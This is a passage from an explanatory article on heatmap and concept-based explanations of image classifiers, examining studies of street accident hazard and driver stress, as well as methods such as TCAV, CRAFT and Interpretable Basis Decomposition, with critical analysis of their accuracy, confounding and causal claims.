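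*CROCODILE* (Zhang, Deguchi and colleagues, 2024) aims to increase the share of the heatmap that falls on all objects combined, which it calls the "objectification degree". It treats a higher share as a better explanation because people think in terms of objects. The network first gets extra training on about 200,000 images from BDD100K. This training makes the features at the location of the largest object resemble those the network computes from a crop of that object alone, so that the surroundings mix in less. The network then learns from 500 video clips to predict whether the car could accelerate, steer left or steer right.

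The share on objects rose with extra training and was higher than every baseline's on all three types of network tested. Five licensed drivers rated how persuasive the heatmaps from one type of network were, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 2.48 for the ordinary network, 2.70 for an earlier method that adds object detection and 3.44 for CROCODILE. But the driving predictions became less accurate with longer training. Zhang and colleagues call this a typical trade-off between accuracy and explainability. A simpler explanation is that the network lost useful evidence. Whether a car can steer left depends partly on lane markings and free road, but a heatmap that highlights them gets a low score because the measure counts only objects.

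## What the method found about accident hazard and driver stress

Two lines of research, both largely from the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya (UOC) in Barcelona, have used this pipeline to explain what makes a street dangerous or a drive stressful. Both draw conclusions that go well beyond the classifier. The hazard study proposes changes to real streets, and the stress study lists what drivers supposedly find most stressful.

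### An accident within 50 metres

Bustos and colleagues combined accident records from Barcelona, Madrid and San Francisco with street photographs taken in the direction of traffic. They labelled a photograph "dangerous" if at least one accident had happened within 50 metres of it, and "safe" otherwise. Each photograph got one label for accidents between vehicles and another for accidents between a vehicle and a pedestrian, because the two kinds tend to happen in different places.

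Barcelona has 177,645 images and 86,414 accidents, and Madrid has 704,950 images and 76,026 accidents, both for 2010 to 2018. San Francisco has 162,530 images but only 15,492 accidents, because its records cover 2015 to 2017. "Safe" is therefore a weaker claim there, meaning three years without a recorded accident instead of nine.

The label also doesn't account for how many people use a street. Suppose two streets pose the same small risk to each walker, but one averages two pedestrian accidents in nine years and the other, with a twentieth as many walkers, averages 0.1. If accidents happen independently, the busy street has an 86 per cent chance of at least one accident in that time and the quiet street a 10 per cent chance. A classifier that only detected crowds would therefore predict these labels well without measuring the risk to each walker.

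The trained classifiers placed the hazard to pedestrians mainly in the dense, old centres of Barcelona and Madrid, and the hazard to vehicles mainly around arterial roads. In *Predicting the impact of urban change in pedestrian and road safety*, Bustos, Rhoads and colleagues (2022) later estimated how much traffic passes each point in Barcelona and found that the predicted hazard rose with it for both pedestrians and vehicles. They acknowledge that a hazardous-looking place with almost no traffic may not be much of a problem, while a less hazardous one with heavy traffic may have many accidents.

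### A network with one new layer

The classifier in the hazard study is a 50-layer ResNet already trained to recognise the objects in ImageNet. Bustos and colleagues replaced its last layer with one that has two outputs, dangerous and safe, and trained only this layer. Their hazard index is the softmax probability of "dangerous". They trained six classifiers, one for each combination of city and kind of accident.

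A standard ResNet-50 has 2,048 feature maps before its last layer, so this training adjusted only 4,096 weights and two constants. All six classifiers compute identical feature maps from a given photograph, so their heatmaps differ only because their last layers weight those maps differently. In one San Francisco example, the heatmaps for pedestrian and vehicle accidents highlight different parts of the street, although the network had not learned any of the features from accident data.

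Bustos and colleagues report accuracies between 0.74 and 0.82 and call them outstanding. The table compares these with the accuracy of giving every photograph in a city the more common label. The published error rates imply that between 46 and 52 per cent of the test photographs were dangerous, perhaps because the team balanced the two classes. But in San Francisco, only 17.4 per cent of all photographs had a pedestrian accident nearby. The third column therefore estimates each classifier's accuracy at the city's actual proportion of dangerous photographs, assuming that it recognises dangerous and safe photographs as reliably as in the test.

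| City and kind of accident | Reported accuracy | Estimated accuracy at the city's frequencies | Always giving the more common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barcelona, pedestrian | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Barcelona, vehicle | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Madrid, pedestrian | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Madrid, vehicle | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| San Francisco, pedestrian | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| San Francisco, vehicle | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.64 |

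Four of the six classifiers clearly beat the simple rule. The San Francisco pedestrian classifier barely does, and given how often dangerous places occur in the city, nearly half of its warnings would be false. It is still informative because it finds 63 per cent of the dangerous places, which its accuracy barely reflects.

The Barcelona vehicle classifier may also be less impressive than it looks. The 2021 study reports that 61.8 per cent of photographs were dangerous for 2010 to 2018. The follow-up has the same number of photographs but reports 75.7 per cent for 2014 to 2017 alone. A longer period cannot have fewer places with an accident if the labelling rule is the same, so the two figures cannot have the same basis. At 75.7 per cent, calling every photograph dangerous would score 0.76, and the classifier would score about 0.80.

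The team also divided Barcelona's photographs into four levels by the number of pedestrian accidents nearby, from none to more than five. Averaged over the levels, the classifier was right 47 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The images evidently contain some information about accident numbers, but not enough to rank individual streets with much confidence.

### Training and test images from the same street

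Bustos and colleagues randomly assigned 90 per cent of the photographs to training and 10 per cent to testing. Random splitting is standard for unrelated images, but these photographs were on average only about 15 metres apart. On a long, straight street, each test photograph would have about six others within 50 metres, and the chance that none of the six is in the training set is one in a million.

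Neighbouring photographs show much of the same street and usually share a label. Two circles of 50-metre radius with centres 15 metres apart share 81 per cent of their area, so an accident that causes one photograph to be labelled dangerous will usually do the same for the next. The classifier can therefore score well by recognising particular stretches of street, which would be of little use in a new district.

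It is hard to say how much this inflated the accuracy. Training only one layer limits memorisation, because 4,096 weights cannot store the details of some 160,000 Barcelona photographs. The weights could still capture how a neighbourhood looks, such as its paving and façades, and nothing about what makes it dangerous. The main paper's supplement reports results for different radii, but those test a different choice. A better test of the classifier would hold out whole districts, or train it in Barcelona and test it in Madrid.

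### People in Barcelona, sidewalks in San Francisco

To find which objects the hazard scores depended on, Bustos and colleagues computed Grad-CAM++ heatmaps and matched them with 19 object categories from PSPNet, a segmentation network trained on street scenes. They then compared photographs that had a hazard index above 0.66 with those that had an index below 0.33. The over-representation ratios therefore describe streets that the network rated dangerous or safe, whether or not accidents had happened there.

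In central Barcelona, people were over-represented in dangerous scenes for both pedestrian and vehicle accidents. Visible sky was associated with low hazard for pedestrians, and buildings with low hazard for vehicles. Scenes without vegetation also seemed more likely to be rated safe for vehicles. The results for Madrid were similar. In San Francisco, sidewalks were the objects most strongly linked to pedestrian hazard.

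Bustos and colleagues suggest that the cities differ in layout and in how much people walk. This is quite possible, but the data also differ. The San Francisco photographs came from Mapillary, where the public uploads street images. They were taken with different cameras in different light, mostly on busy streets, and did not cover central San Francisco. A fairer comparison would use the same image source and the same years of accident records for all three cities.

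The results for safe scenes are harder to interpret than they look, because the paper describes heatmaps only for the class "dangerous". If the team also used those maps for safe scenes, a high value for the sky would mean that most of the weak evidence for danger lay there, not that the sky made the network rate the street safe. The maps would not show evidence against danger, because Grad-CAM++, unlike plain CAM, drops it.

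An area ratio would show whether dangerous scenes simply contained more people. Even if the heatmaps added information beyond that, it would be sensible for a network to rely on people when predicting this label, because pedestrian accidents cannot happen where there are no pedestrians. A faithful heatmap might still show only that accidents happen where people are.

The team limited this analysis to the city centre because including other areas would have exaggerated vegetation and sky in low-risk scenes. The precaution is reasonable, but it also shows that the object list depends strongly on which part of the city a photograph comes from.

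### Counting the borders between objects

Heatmap shares leave out how objects are arranged, so Bustos and colleagues added a measure they call scene disorder. It uses only the segmented image. For every pixel, the software checks the neighbour to the right and the neighbour below, and adds 1 whenever the category changes:

$$SD = \sum_{i,j} \Big(\delta[I_{i,j} \neq I_{i,j+1}] + \delta[I_{i,j} \neq I_{i+1,j}]\Big),$$

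where $I_{i,j}$ is the category at row $i$ and column $j$, and $\delta$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The team then rescaled the result to run from 0 to 1.

In effect, this measures the total length of the borders between categories. A one-pixel person in the middle of a road adds 4. Two such people add 8 if they are apart but only 6 if they are side by side, because no border separates pixels of the same category. A dense crowd can therefore score lower than the same number of people scattered across the street. Errors that break an object into fragments raise the score.

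Disordered scenes tended to have higher hazard indices in Barcelona and, more clearly, in Madrid. In San Francisco, disorder was high where both hazards were close to 1, but otherwise had no clear relation to hazard. The proposed explanation, that complicated scenes divide people's attention, is plausible, and UOC (2021) cautiously described the research as looking into a correlation between complexity and accidents. But busy streets also have more people, cars and signs, and therefore more borders. Comparing streets with equal traffic would help separate the effects of distraction from those of exposure.

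### Searching for a similar but safer street

The most ambitious part of the hazard study turns the heatmaps into proposals. Bustos and colleagues describe each photograph by a list of 19 areas, one per object category. For a dangerous street, they leave out every region where the heatmap for pedestrian hazard reaches 0.7 or more, and then search the city for the five photographs whose areas are closest to what remains. If $\tilde{v}_i$ is the reduced list for street $i$ and $v_j$ the full list for street $j$, the search is

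$$\min_j \lVert \tilde{v}_i - v_j \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad H_P^j < H_P^i \ \text{ and } \ H_V^j < H_V^i,$$

where $H_P$ and $H_V$ are the hazard indices for pedestrians and vehicles. The differences between the street and its matches are the proposed changes.

Suppose a street scene is 40 per cent road, 35 per cent building and 4 per cent people, and the heatmap is above 0.7 on all the people. The software looks for a street with similar amounts of road and building but no people. A planner can widen a pavement or move a kiosk, but cannot simply remove the pedestrians. Bustos and colleagues intend the tool to be used with people who can reject unrealistic suggestions, which helps in cases like this.

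In Barcelona, the most common proposals replaced road and buildings with greenery, and buildings with open sky. The examples mostly removed objects from sidewalks. In the object analysis for the city centre, however, buildings were associated with low hazard for vehicles, and a lack of vegetation seemed favourable. The search covers the whole city, so it can match a central street with one in the greener outskirts, a comparison the object analysis was designed to avoid.

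The study reports that many streets could improve, some dramatically, while a search that ignored the hazard index produced no reliable gain. This comparison was bound to favour the method, because its constraints accept only photographs with lower scores. Even if the hazard index were a random number, the search would "improve" every street for which it could find a lower pair of numbers. It might also favour the classifier's mistakes, because a dangerous street can qualify as a match if the classifier underrates it.

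### What happened when streets changed

The follow-up comes closer to a real test. Bustos and colleagues paired 138,000 photographs of Barcelona from 2010 with photographs of the same places from 2017, then compared the change in the hazard index with the change in accidents between 2010–2013 and 2014–2017.

For pedestrians, the index rose at 61 per cent of the places where accidents had increased and fell at 60 per cent of those where accidents had decreased. For vehicles, the figures were 62 and 48 per cent, the second of which is no better than chance. The averages are about 61 per cent for pedestrians and 55 per cent for vehicles. Bustos and colleagues also report higher figures, between 68 and 78 per cent, but these allow the index a margin of error of 0.05.

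Even the lower figures do not measure forecasting ability. The team trained the two classifiers on the full collection from both periods, so the labels already contained information about the later accidents. When the team kept only pairs in which the classifier had labelled both photographs correctly, agreement for pedestrians rose to about 70 per cent, but a planner could not select those pairs before knowing where accidents would happen.

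The comparison uses each place as its own control, so the width of the street or its distance from the centre cannot explain the result unless it changed. However, traffic can change, and so can the number of people in view when the camera passed. In one example, pedestrian accidents fell from nine to two after the city added a crossing and a walkable median. This is encouraging, but one street chosen for illustration cannot show that the crossing caused the drop, especially since places with unusually many accidents in one period often have fewer in the next by chance.

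None of these changes came from the search for safer streets. Testing its proposals would require building some of them and comparing later accidents there with those on similar, unchanged streets.

### Stress on the roads of Tunis

The stress research uses AffectiveROAD, a public collection of driving videos from Tunis with a continuous stress score that the drivers provided. Researchers divide the score into low, medium and high, and train a network to predict the level from the view of the road.

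*Predicting Driver Self-Reported Stress by Analyzing the Road Scene*, the 2021 paper that computed over-representation ratios from object areas, compares three ways to predict stress. A classifier given only the area of each object reached an accuracy of 0.64, a network given single frames reached 0.68, and one given video reached 0.72. Random guessing would give 0.33.

The result for object areas is perhaps the most useful of the three. That classifier had no information about motion, colour or position in the frame, yet it achieved about 80 per cent of the video network's gain over guessing. For this task, a list of objects therefore summarises the visual information about stress fairly well.

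This does not show that the image network used those objects. Areas of road, sky, buildings and people may just indicate the kind of road, and an image network could recognise a highway from its barriers or surface texture. The two classifiers could therefore make similar predictions from different evidence. One could test this by checking whether they make the same mistakes, or by changing the objects in the images and seeing whether both predictions change.

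A classifier built on areas has the practical advantage that its inputs already have names, so nobody has to compute a heatmap and guess which object lies under it. A researcher can change the area of "person" and see the new prediction. But the areas must add up to the whole image, so one object's area can grow only if others shrink, and the effect of "more people" depends on whether they replace road or buildings.

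The researchers tested on nine drivers, which is too few to draw strong conclusions from the differences between the methods. If each accuracy is an average over drivers, a change of 0.36 in one driver's accuracy would account for the whole 0.04 gap between object areas and single frames. They also examined the heatmaps only by eye, so the 2021 conclusions about objects are based on object areas rather than on what the network used.

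### From single frames to video

*Analyzing the Visual Road Scene for Driver Stress Estimation* (Bustos, Sole-Ribalta and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of models on the same dataset as the earlier paper and added a step, combining class activation maps with segmentation. The best model, a temporal segment network, reached an average accuracy of 0.77. This type of network scores several frames of a clip separately and then combines the scores, in this case with learned weights. Two other video models, one of them a transformer, were statistically equivalent to it, and all three did significantly better than the models that used single frames.

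Weighted frames fit CAM quite naturally. If every frame passes through a network that ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, and $\omega_t$ is the weight of frame $t$, the score for the clip is

$$S_c = \sum_t \omega_t \Big(b_c + \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} M^c_{t,ij}\Big).$$

The clip's score then divides exactly among positions and frames, and the right heatmap for frame $t$ is $\omega_t M^c_t$. The weight $\omega_t$ is easily lost when software rescales each map separately. For example, a frame showing a truck and a frame showing a pedestrian might both have maps with a mean of 2, but weights of 0.9 and 0.1. They contribute 1.8 and 0.2 to the score, but after separate rescaling they look equally strong, and the pedestrian counts as much as the truck in an object list. This exact division isn't possible for models that combine frames nonlinearly.

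The fmread summary *Analyzing the Visual Road Scene for Driver Stress Estimation* describes 13 drives with about 110,000 frames, and clips of 40 seconds at three frames a second. It is a third-party source that gets the paper's publication year wrong, so its details need some caution. It also reports that the team tested each model on a driver left out of training, which is much better than a random split of frames. If the drivers followed the same route, though, a model could still learn which streets are stressful and recognise them when a new driver passed through. The 13 drives also provide far less independent data than the frame count suggests, because consecutive frames show nearly the same scene and the same person's mood.

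### Calm pedestrians and stressful pedestrians

The two stress papers appear to disagree about pedestrians. In the 2021 paper, pedestrians were over-represented in low-stress images. UOC's 2025 announcement, *Seeing pedestrians, lorries and signs are among the aspects that drivers find most stressful*, listed pedestrians and moving vehicles, especially large ones, among the main sources of stress. It also named signs, advertising posters and pedestrian crossings.

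Both can be right because the 2021 ratio uses only the pedestrians' area, while a heatmap share also depends on how bright the map is where they stand. This invented example assumes equal numbers of low-stress and high-stress images and leaves out the medium class.

| Pedestrians | Low-stress images | High-stress images |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 2% | 1% |
| Share per area | 1 | 4 |
| Heatmap share | 2% | 4% |
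| Over-representation ratio, from area | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| Over-representation ratio, from heatmap | 0.67 | 1.33 |

Pedestrians are twice as prominent in the calm images as in the stressful ones, but the network's heatmap is four times as bright on them in the stressful images. Both ratios are correct, since one describes the images and the other describes the heatmap.

Such numbers would arise if, for example, a driver passed people on a wide pavement without concern, then braked for one person who stepped into the road. That person may take up only a small area of the image but matters far more than the people on the pavement. A heatmap could show this difference in importance, which a pixel count would miss.

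Position may also explain why the heatmaps highlight people crossing in front of the car. They are near the middle of the frame, where driving heatmaps may be bright regardless of what is there. The two papers are four years apart and may also differ in their models, choice of frames and object categories. Computing both ratios on the same images would show whether the disagreement comes from the measures or the data. Replacing each frame's heatmap with one from another high-stress frame would then test for the effect of position.

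### Three different claims about a truck

If trucks account for a large share of the heatmap in high-stress scenes, this could support three claims of very different strength: that the classifier used trucks to classify the scenes, that trucks accompany stress, or that trucks cause stress.

Whether the classifier used trucks is a question about the network, so researchers can test it without asking any driver, for instance by removing the trucks from the images and checking whether the score for high stress falls. A heatmap is also relevant evidence if it is faithful and fine enough to separate the truck from the surrounding road.

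Whether trucks accompany stress can be tested without a network, by comparing the drivers' scores when trucks are in view with their scores at other times. Heart-rate recordings from everyday driving also suggest a link, with the largest rises near trucks and buses. The classifier may still not use trucks, perhaps because a crowded lane provides the same information. Or it may use an object that has no general connection with stress but happened to appear at tense moments on a few of the drives.

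Trucks cause stress if drivers would have been less stressed without them on the same road, at the same speed and in the same weather. The classifier's heatmaps do not show that comparison. Training a network to predict stress does not reward it for distinguishing causes from things that merely occur alongside them, since both improve its accuracy.

The type of road is the most obvious confounder. In a hypothetical dataset, 60 of 100 city frames are stressful, compared with 20 of 100 highway frames. Pedestrians appear in half of the city frames and none of the highway frames, and have no effect on stress. Stress is still high in 60 per cent of the frames with pedestrians and only 33 per cent of those without. This difference comes entirely from the type of road, and would disappear if researchers looked only at city frames.

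According to the fmread summary, the heatmaps in low-stress scenes focus on vegetation and fences. The same effect could easily explain this, since a fence may stand along a fast, empty road without calming drivers. In its work on driving and emotion, the Mineta Transportation Institute plotted both the share of tree pixels and drivers' emotional responses by type of road, which is a sensible way to look for this problem. The stress studies would be more convincing if they compared stressful and calm moments on the same road, much as the hazard follow-up compared each street with itself.

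UOC publicly describes the 2025 results in causal terms. It states that pedestrians and large vehicles "generate most stress", and quotes Cristina Bustos as saying that the listed elements raise drivers' stress by making the scene more complex and mentally demanding. The paper's abstract uses similar language, referring to elements that "contribute the most to high levels of stress". That phrase could refer to contributions to the classifier's predicted score, but most readers will take it to mean contributions to the stress the driver felt.

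Bustos also says in the release that there are no immediate plans to apply the results, because the study involved a limited number of drivers. The release nonetheless suggests that planners could use the list to reduce stress and improve road safety. The list includes pedestrian crossings, however, and the tension drivers may well feel when approaching one may be part of why they slow down. Removing crossings to keep drivers calm could make streets more dangerous for pedestrians.

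## Breaking a class score into named concepts

In the stress results, "truck" and "pedestrian" are labels for regions where a heatmap was bright. They don't show which property of a truck raised the score. It could be the truck's shape, its colour, the texture of its side panels or the congested road around it, and a segmentation network would label the pixels "truck" in every case.

A class score can depend heavily on colour, and also on an object's usual surroundings and people's habits. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) found that redness was important to a widely used network's score for "fire engine". *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) describes a ResNet50 that labelled an astronaut on the Moon "shovel", and traces the error to features that usually respond to dirt and to ski pants, which people tend to wear when they shovel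 snow. An object list for the same picture would have shown "person", which doesn't explain the mistake.

Both papers look for the missing information in the network's features. A ResNet-50 averages each of 2,048 feature maps and passes the averages to its last layer, so each image corresponds to a point in a space with 2,048 dimensions. If images with more red lie further along some direction in that space, that direction can serve as a concept vector for "red".

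### A detector for each concept

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, use concept vectors to split a CAM heatmap into named parts. They take the concepts from Broden, a collection of images in which people have marked the pixels belonging to each of more than a thousand concepts. They keep only objects and parts of objects with at least 10 images each, which leaves 660 concepts and about 30,000 images.

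For each concept, the method shrinks the pixel labels to the size of the feature grid, then trains a linear classifier to predict from the feature values at one position whether the concept is present there. Positions without the concept far outnumber those with it, so training uses 20 negative examples for each positive one and searches five times for negatives that are hard to classify. The trained classifier has one weight per feature map. Centring these weights and rescaling them to a length of 1 gives the concept vector.

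The detectors' mean average precision was 0.625 for AlexNet, 0.691 for VGG16, 0.784 for ResNet18 and 0.804 for ResNet50. A detector scores 1 if it ranks every position with the concept above every position without it. All four networks were trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene.

### Writing the class weights as a sum of concepts

Write $\mathbf{w}^c$ for the list of class weights $w^c_k$ and $\mathbf{q}_n$ for the vector of concept $n$. The method looks for a few concepts whose weighted sum comes close to the class weights:

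$$\mathbf{w}^c = \lambda_1\mathbf{q}_1 + \dots + \lambda_N\mathbf{q}_N + \mathbf{r}, \qquad \lambda_n > 0.$$

The vector $\mathbf{r}$ is whatever the chosen concepts leave over. Concepts enter one at a time. At each step the method tries every remaining concept, refits all the coefficients, and keeps the concept that leaves the shortest $\mathbf{r}$:

$$\min_{\mathbf{q}}\ \min_{\lambda > 0}\ \Big\lVert \mathbf{w}^c - \sum_{n=1}^{N}\lambda_n\mathbf{q}_n - \lambda_{N+1}\mathbf{q}\Big\rVert .$$

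Since the class score is a constant plus the class weights times the pooled features $\mathbf{m}$, it splits in the same way:

$$s_c = b_c + \sum_{n}\lambda_n\,\mathbf{q}_n\!\cdot\mathbf{m} + \mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{m}.$$

The last term is the residual. Using the features $\mathbf{A}_{ij}$ at one position instead of their means gives one heatmap per concept, plus one for the residual:

$$M^c_{ij} = \sum_{n}\lambda_n\,\mathbf{q}_n\!\cdot\mathbf{A}_{ij} + \mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{A}_{ij}.$$

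These add up exactly to the CAM heatmap, for the same reason that the CAM heatmap averages to the score.

To see this in numbers, give the rain classifier a third feature map that responds to dull colours. It has the value 1 at all four positions and a weight of 0.5, so the class weights are now 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The concept list contains only "sky", with the vector (1, 0, 0), and "road", with the vector (0, 1, 0). The method chooses sky first, then road, and the heatmap splits into

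$$\begin{pmatrix}4.5&0.5\\0.5&1.5\end{pmatrix} = \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{sky}} + \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{road}} + \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{residual}}.$$

The means are 1 for sky, 0.25 for road and 0.5 for the residual, which add up to the score of 1.75. Their shares of the score are 57, 14 and 29 per cent. The dull colours fall into the residual because the list has no name for them. The reflections are counted as "road", the nearest name available.

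For a photograph that a network classified as a living room, Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute 24.8 per cent of the score to "wall", 9.3 per cent to "sofa" and 6.25 per cent to "table". The residual accounts for 40.2 per cent, and concepts they don't list account for the remaining 19 per cent or so.

The decomposition allows only positive coefficients because people find "not a sofa" harder to understand than "sofa". As a result, it cannot name evidence against a class. In the original two-map example, fog had weights of 1 and −0.5, so the method would name the sky and leave the reflections in the residual. Decomposing the difference between two classes' weights can avoid this problem. Rain minus fog gives (0, 1), which is the road vector, so "road" alone would explain why the network scored rain above fog.

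For networks with several fully connected layers, the same procedure works on Grad-CAM's weights. Those weights change from image to image, so each photograph needs its own decomposition, and the parts no longer add up to the class score.

### What the crowd workers rated

Zhou, Sun and colleagues tested the explanations on workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker saw two explanations of the same prediction, attributed to "Robot A" and "Robot B", and rated on a five-point scale which robot was more reasonable. Each explanation showed at most four heatmaps, with the brightest 20 per cent of each marked, and included concept names if the method supplied them. For each network and pair of methods, at least 40 workers gave 200 ratings.

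On average, the workers preferred the decomposition to CAM, Grad-CAM and an older naming method, Network Dissection, for all four networks. The paper plots the preferences as bars without percentages, so the size of the advantage is hard to state. In a second experiment, workers saw two explanations from the same method, each for a different network that had made the same prediction. Workers could tell from the decompositions that ResNet50 was more trustworthy than AlexNet, VGG16 or ResNet18. The decompositions did better than CAM in this experiment, and about as well as Grad-CAM or marginally better.

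According to the abstract, the method's explanations are more faithful, but the workers' ratings cannot establish this. The workers judged whether an explanation was reasonable, which measures plausibility. A list containing "stove" and "work surface" makes a kitchen prediction look sensible even if the network used neither. The better argument for faithfulness is that the parts add up to the score, although it remains open whether they have the right names.

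### Single units, single concepts and unnamed concepts

Network Dissection labels individual feature maps with concepts. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) enlarge each feature map, keep its most active 0.5 per cent of positions, and measure their overlap with the regions labelled for each concept in the Broden dataset. A feature map counts as a detector for a concept if the overlap, divided by the total area the two regions cover, exceeds 0.04. This threshold is low, since two regions of equal size pass it when they share about 8 per cent of their area.

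The names can also be too specific. In one AlexNet, the method labelled as "crosswalk" a feature map that human raters described as "horizontal lines", a difference that would matter a lot in a driving classifier. When Zhou, Bau and colleagues rotated the feature space at random, 80 per cent of the distinct detectors disappeared, although the rotated features contained the same information. Individual feature maps are therefore more meaningful than arbitrary directions, but the method can miss a concept spread over several maps.

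TCAV, the method of Kim and colleagues, tests one concept at a time. The user collects pictures of the concept, sometimes as few as 30, and a linear classifier learns to separate them from random pictures in feature space. The direction it finds is the concept vector $\mathbf{v}$. The sensitivity of the class score to the concept is

$$S(x) = \nabla s_c(x)\cdot\mathbf{v},$$

where the gradient is with respect to the features of image $x$. The TCAV score is the fraction of the class's images for which $S(x)$ is positive. Even random pictures produce some vector, so Kim and colleagues typically repeat the training 500 times with different random images and discard concepts whose scores don't differ significantly from 0.5. *FastCAV* (2025) offers a quicker way to compute the vectors.

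"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" tested TCAV on pictures of cabs, cucumbers and zebras with captions written into the image. Testing each network on pictures without captions gave an estimate of whether it had relied on the object or the word. The TCAV scores closely matched this estimate, while people who looked at heatmaps chose correctly between the object and the word only 52 per cent of the time, about as often as by guessing.

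In a network with global average pooling, however, TCAV is not very informative at the last convolutional layer. The gradient there is the same for every image, so each concept vector gets a score of exactly 0 or 1. Graded scores require an earlier layer or a measure that keeps the magnitude of $S(x)$.

CRAFT does without a list of concepts. Fel and colleagues take images that the network assigned to one class, cut them into crops, and factorise the crops' pooled features:

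$$\mathbf{A} \approx \mathbf{U}\mathbf{W}^{\top}, \qquad \mathbf{U},\mathbf{W}\ge 0.$$

The columns of $\mathbf{W}$ are concept vectors, and $\mathbf{U}$ gives how strongly each concept is present in each crop. People name each concept by looking at the crops with the highest values for it. For the class "chain saw", the concepts seemed to include the engine, the blade, the operator's jeans and the vegetation. If a concept looks like a mix of several things, applying the same procedure to an earlier layer can split it.

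CRAFT ranks concepts by randomly weakening them and measuring how much of the resulting variation in the class score each one accounts for. When only a linear layer follows, a concept's importance is proportional to the square of its contribution, so these figures are not shares of the score. A concept that adds 3 to the score gets nine times the importance of one that adds 1, and the same importance as one that subtracts 3. CRAFT seems to help people, who predicted the network's decisions better with it than with Grad-CAM in two of three tasks.

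*Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff, 2023) also finds concepts without labels, but its decomposition is exact. It groups feature vectors into clusters, lets each concept span several directions, and collects everything outside those directions in an orthogonal remainder, so the concept and remainder heatmaps add up to the CAM heatmap. In a photograph of a police van, the concepts appeared to cover windows and livery, blue lights, a building and tyres, and only the remainder lowered the class score.

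Some newer systems name concepts automatically. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) assigns a word to each concept it finds in CLIP's image encoders. *S²COPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) trains a vision-language model to propose concepts, but this produces a new description of each image rather than an explanation of an existing classifier.

| Method | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable Basis Decomposition | Pixel labels for every concept | Evidence against the class; anything not on the list |
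| Network Dissection | Pixel labels, but no training | Concepts spread over several feature maps |
| TCAV | Example pictures of one concept | Concepts nobody thought to test; where the concept is; its share of the score |
| CRAFT | Images of one class and non-negative features | The sign of a concept's effect; concepts that people cannot recognise in the crops |
| MCD | Images, and a linear last layer for exact sums | The meaning of the remainder |

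### Grad-CAM and CRAFT on three architectures

The quality of these explanations also depends on the network. In *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability*, Göller, Amjad and colleagues (2026) trained VGG16, ResNet50 and the more modern ConvNeXt-Tiny on three sets of 80 ImageNet classes. They saved each network at 10 stages of training, with accuracies from about 10 to 80 per cent, and applied Grad-CAM and CRAFT to all 90 versions.

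As ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny became more accurate, removing the concepts that CRAFT ranked highest had a larger effect on the predictions. VGG16 did not show this trend. The correlation between importance and the change in the prediction had no consistent trend for either method.

Grad-CAM heatmaps became more concentrated with training in VGG16 and, to a lesser degree, in ResNet50. They also became more sensitive to small changes in the image. CRAFT's combined heatmaps were much more stable, which Göller and colleagues attribute to heavy smoothing, but they stayed complex throughout training. Stability alone does not make a heatmap good, because one that never changed would be perfectly stable. In the two more complex networks, CRAFT's explanations also became less dependent on the learned weights as accuracy rose.

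The abstract reports lower sensitivity as training progresses, which is more favourable than these results. I would not choose an architecture for a driving classifier based on this evidence, especially because all the images came from ImageNet.

 The study is better read as a warning that findings about one network may not carry over to another.

### When an empty road counts as a car

Cars usually stand on roads, so a car detector trained on photographs can also learn features of the road. In a simple example, a classifier has two features, asphalt and vehicle bodywork, and gives each a weight of 1. The vector for "road" is (1, 0), but the car detector has partly learned asphalt, so the vector for "car" is (0.6, 0.8). The method picks car first because fitting the classifier's weight vector with car alone leaves a remainder of length 0.2, while road alone leaves 1. With both included, the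 coefficients are 1.25 for car and 0.25 for road.

Given a photograph of an empty road, with an average of 2 for asphalt and 0 for bodywork, this classifier produces a score of 2. The decomposition assigns 1.5 of that to "car" and 0.5 to "road", so it attributes 75 per cent of the score to cars, although the picture contains none and the residual is zero.

Training the detector on difficult negatives, such as empty roads, reduces this overlap but may not remove it. *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations* (Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas, 2023) reports an average angle of 85.7 degrees between the 660 concept vectors of a ResNet18, close to the right angle at which two concepts don't overlap at all. The closest pair was 45.5 degrees apart, and the car and road in the example are 53 degrees apart.

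This may explain an odd result for Places365, in which VGG16 correctly recognised a crosswalk but the decomposition listed "airplane" among its main reasons. Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest that the network may have been right for the wrong reasons. The airplane detector may also have responded to tarmac. When Zhou, Bau and colleagues followed an AlexNet through training, one of its feature maps detected roads before it detected airplanes, and another detected roads before cars. A good check is to see whether the "airplane" heatmap lies on the road surface. Another is to use TCAV to train a vector on pictures of cars against pictures of empty roads, which leaves out most of what the two have in common.

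### How much depends on the concept list

The 660 concepts are all objects and parts. Broden also includes colours, textures and materials, but Zhou, Sun and colleagues left them out, so their experiments could not have shown that a network relied on the colour red instead of fire engines. The list would be a poor choice for weather, where colour and texture may be most of the evidence.

The explanation also depends on which photographs are used to represent the concepts. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained one ResNet18 scene classifier with two different parts of Broden. In a simple regression on the labelled concepts, the class "hockey arena" depended on grandstands, goals and ice rinks with one set of images, and on playthings and roads with the other. Network Dissection gave very different names to 60 of the 123 feature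 maps they compared, including one labelled a pool-table detector with one set and a horse detector with the other.

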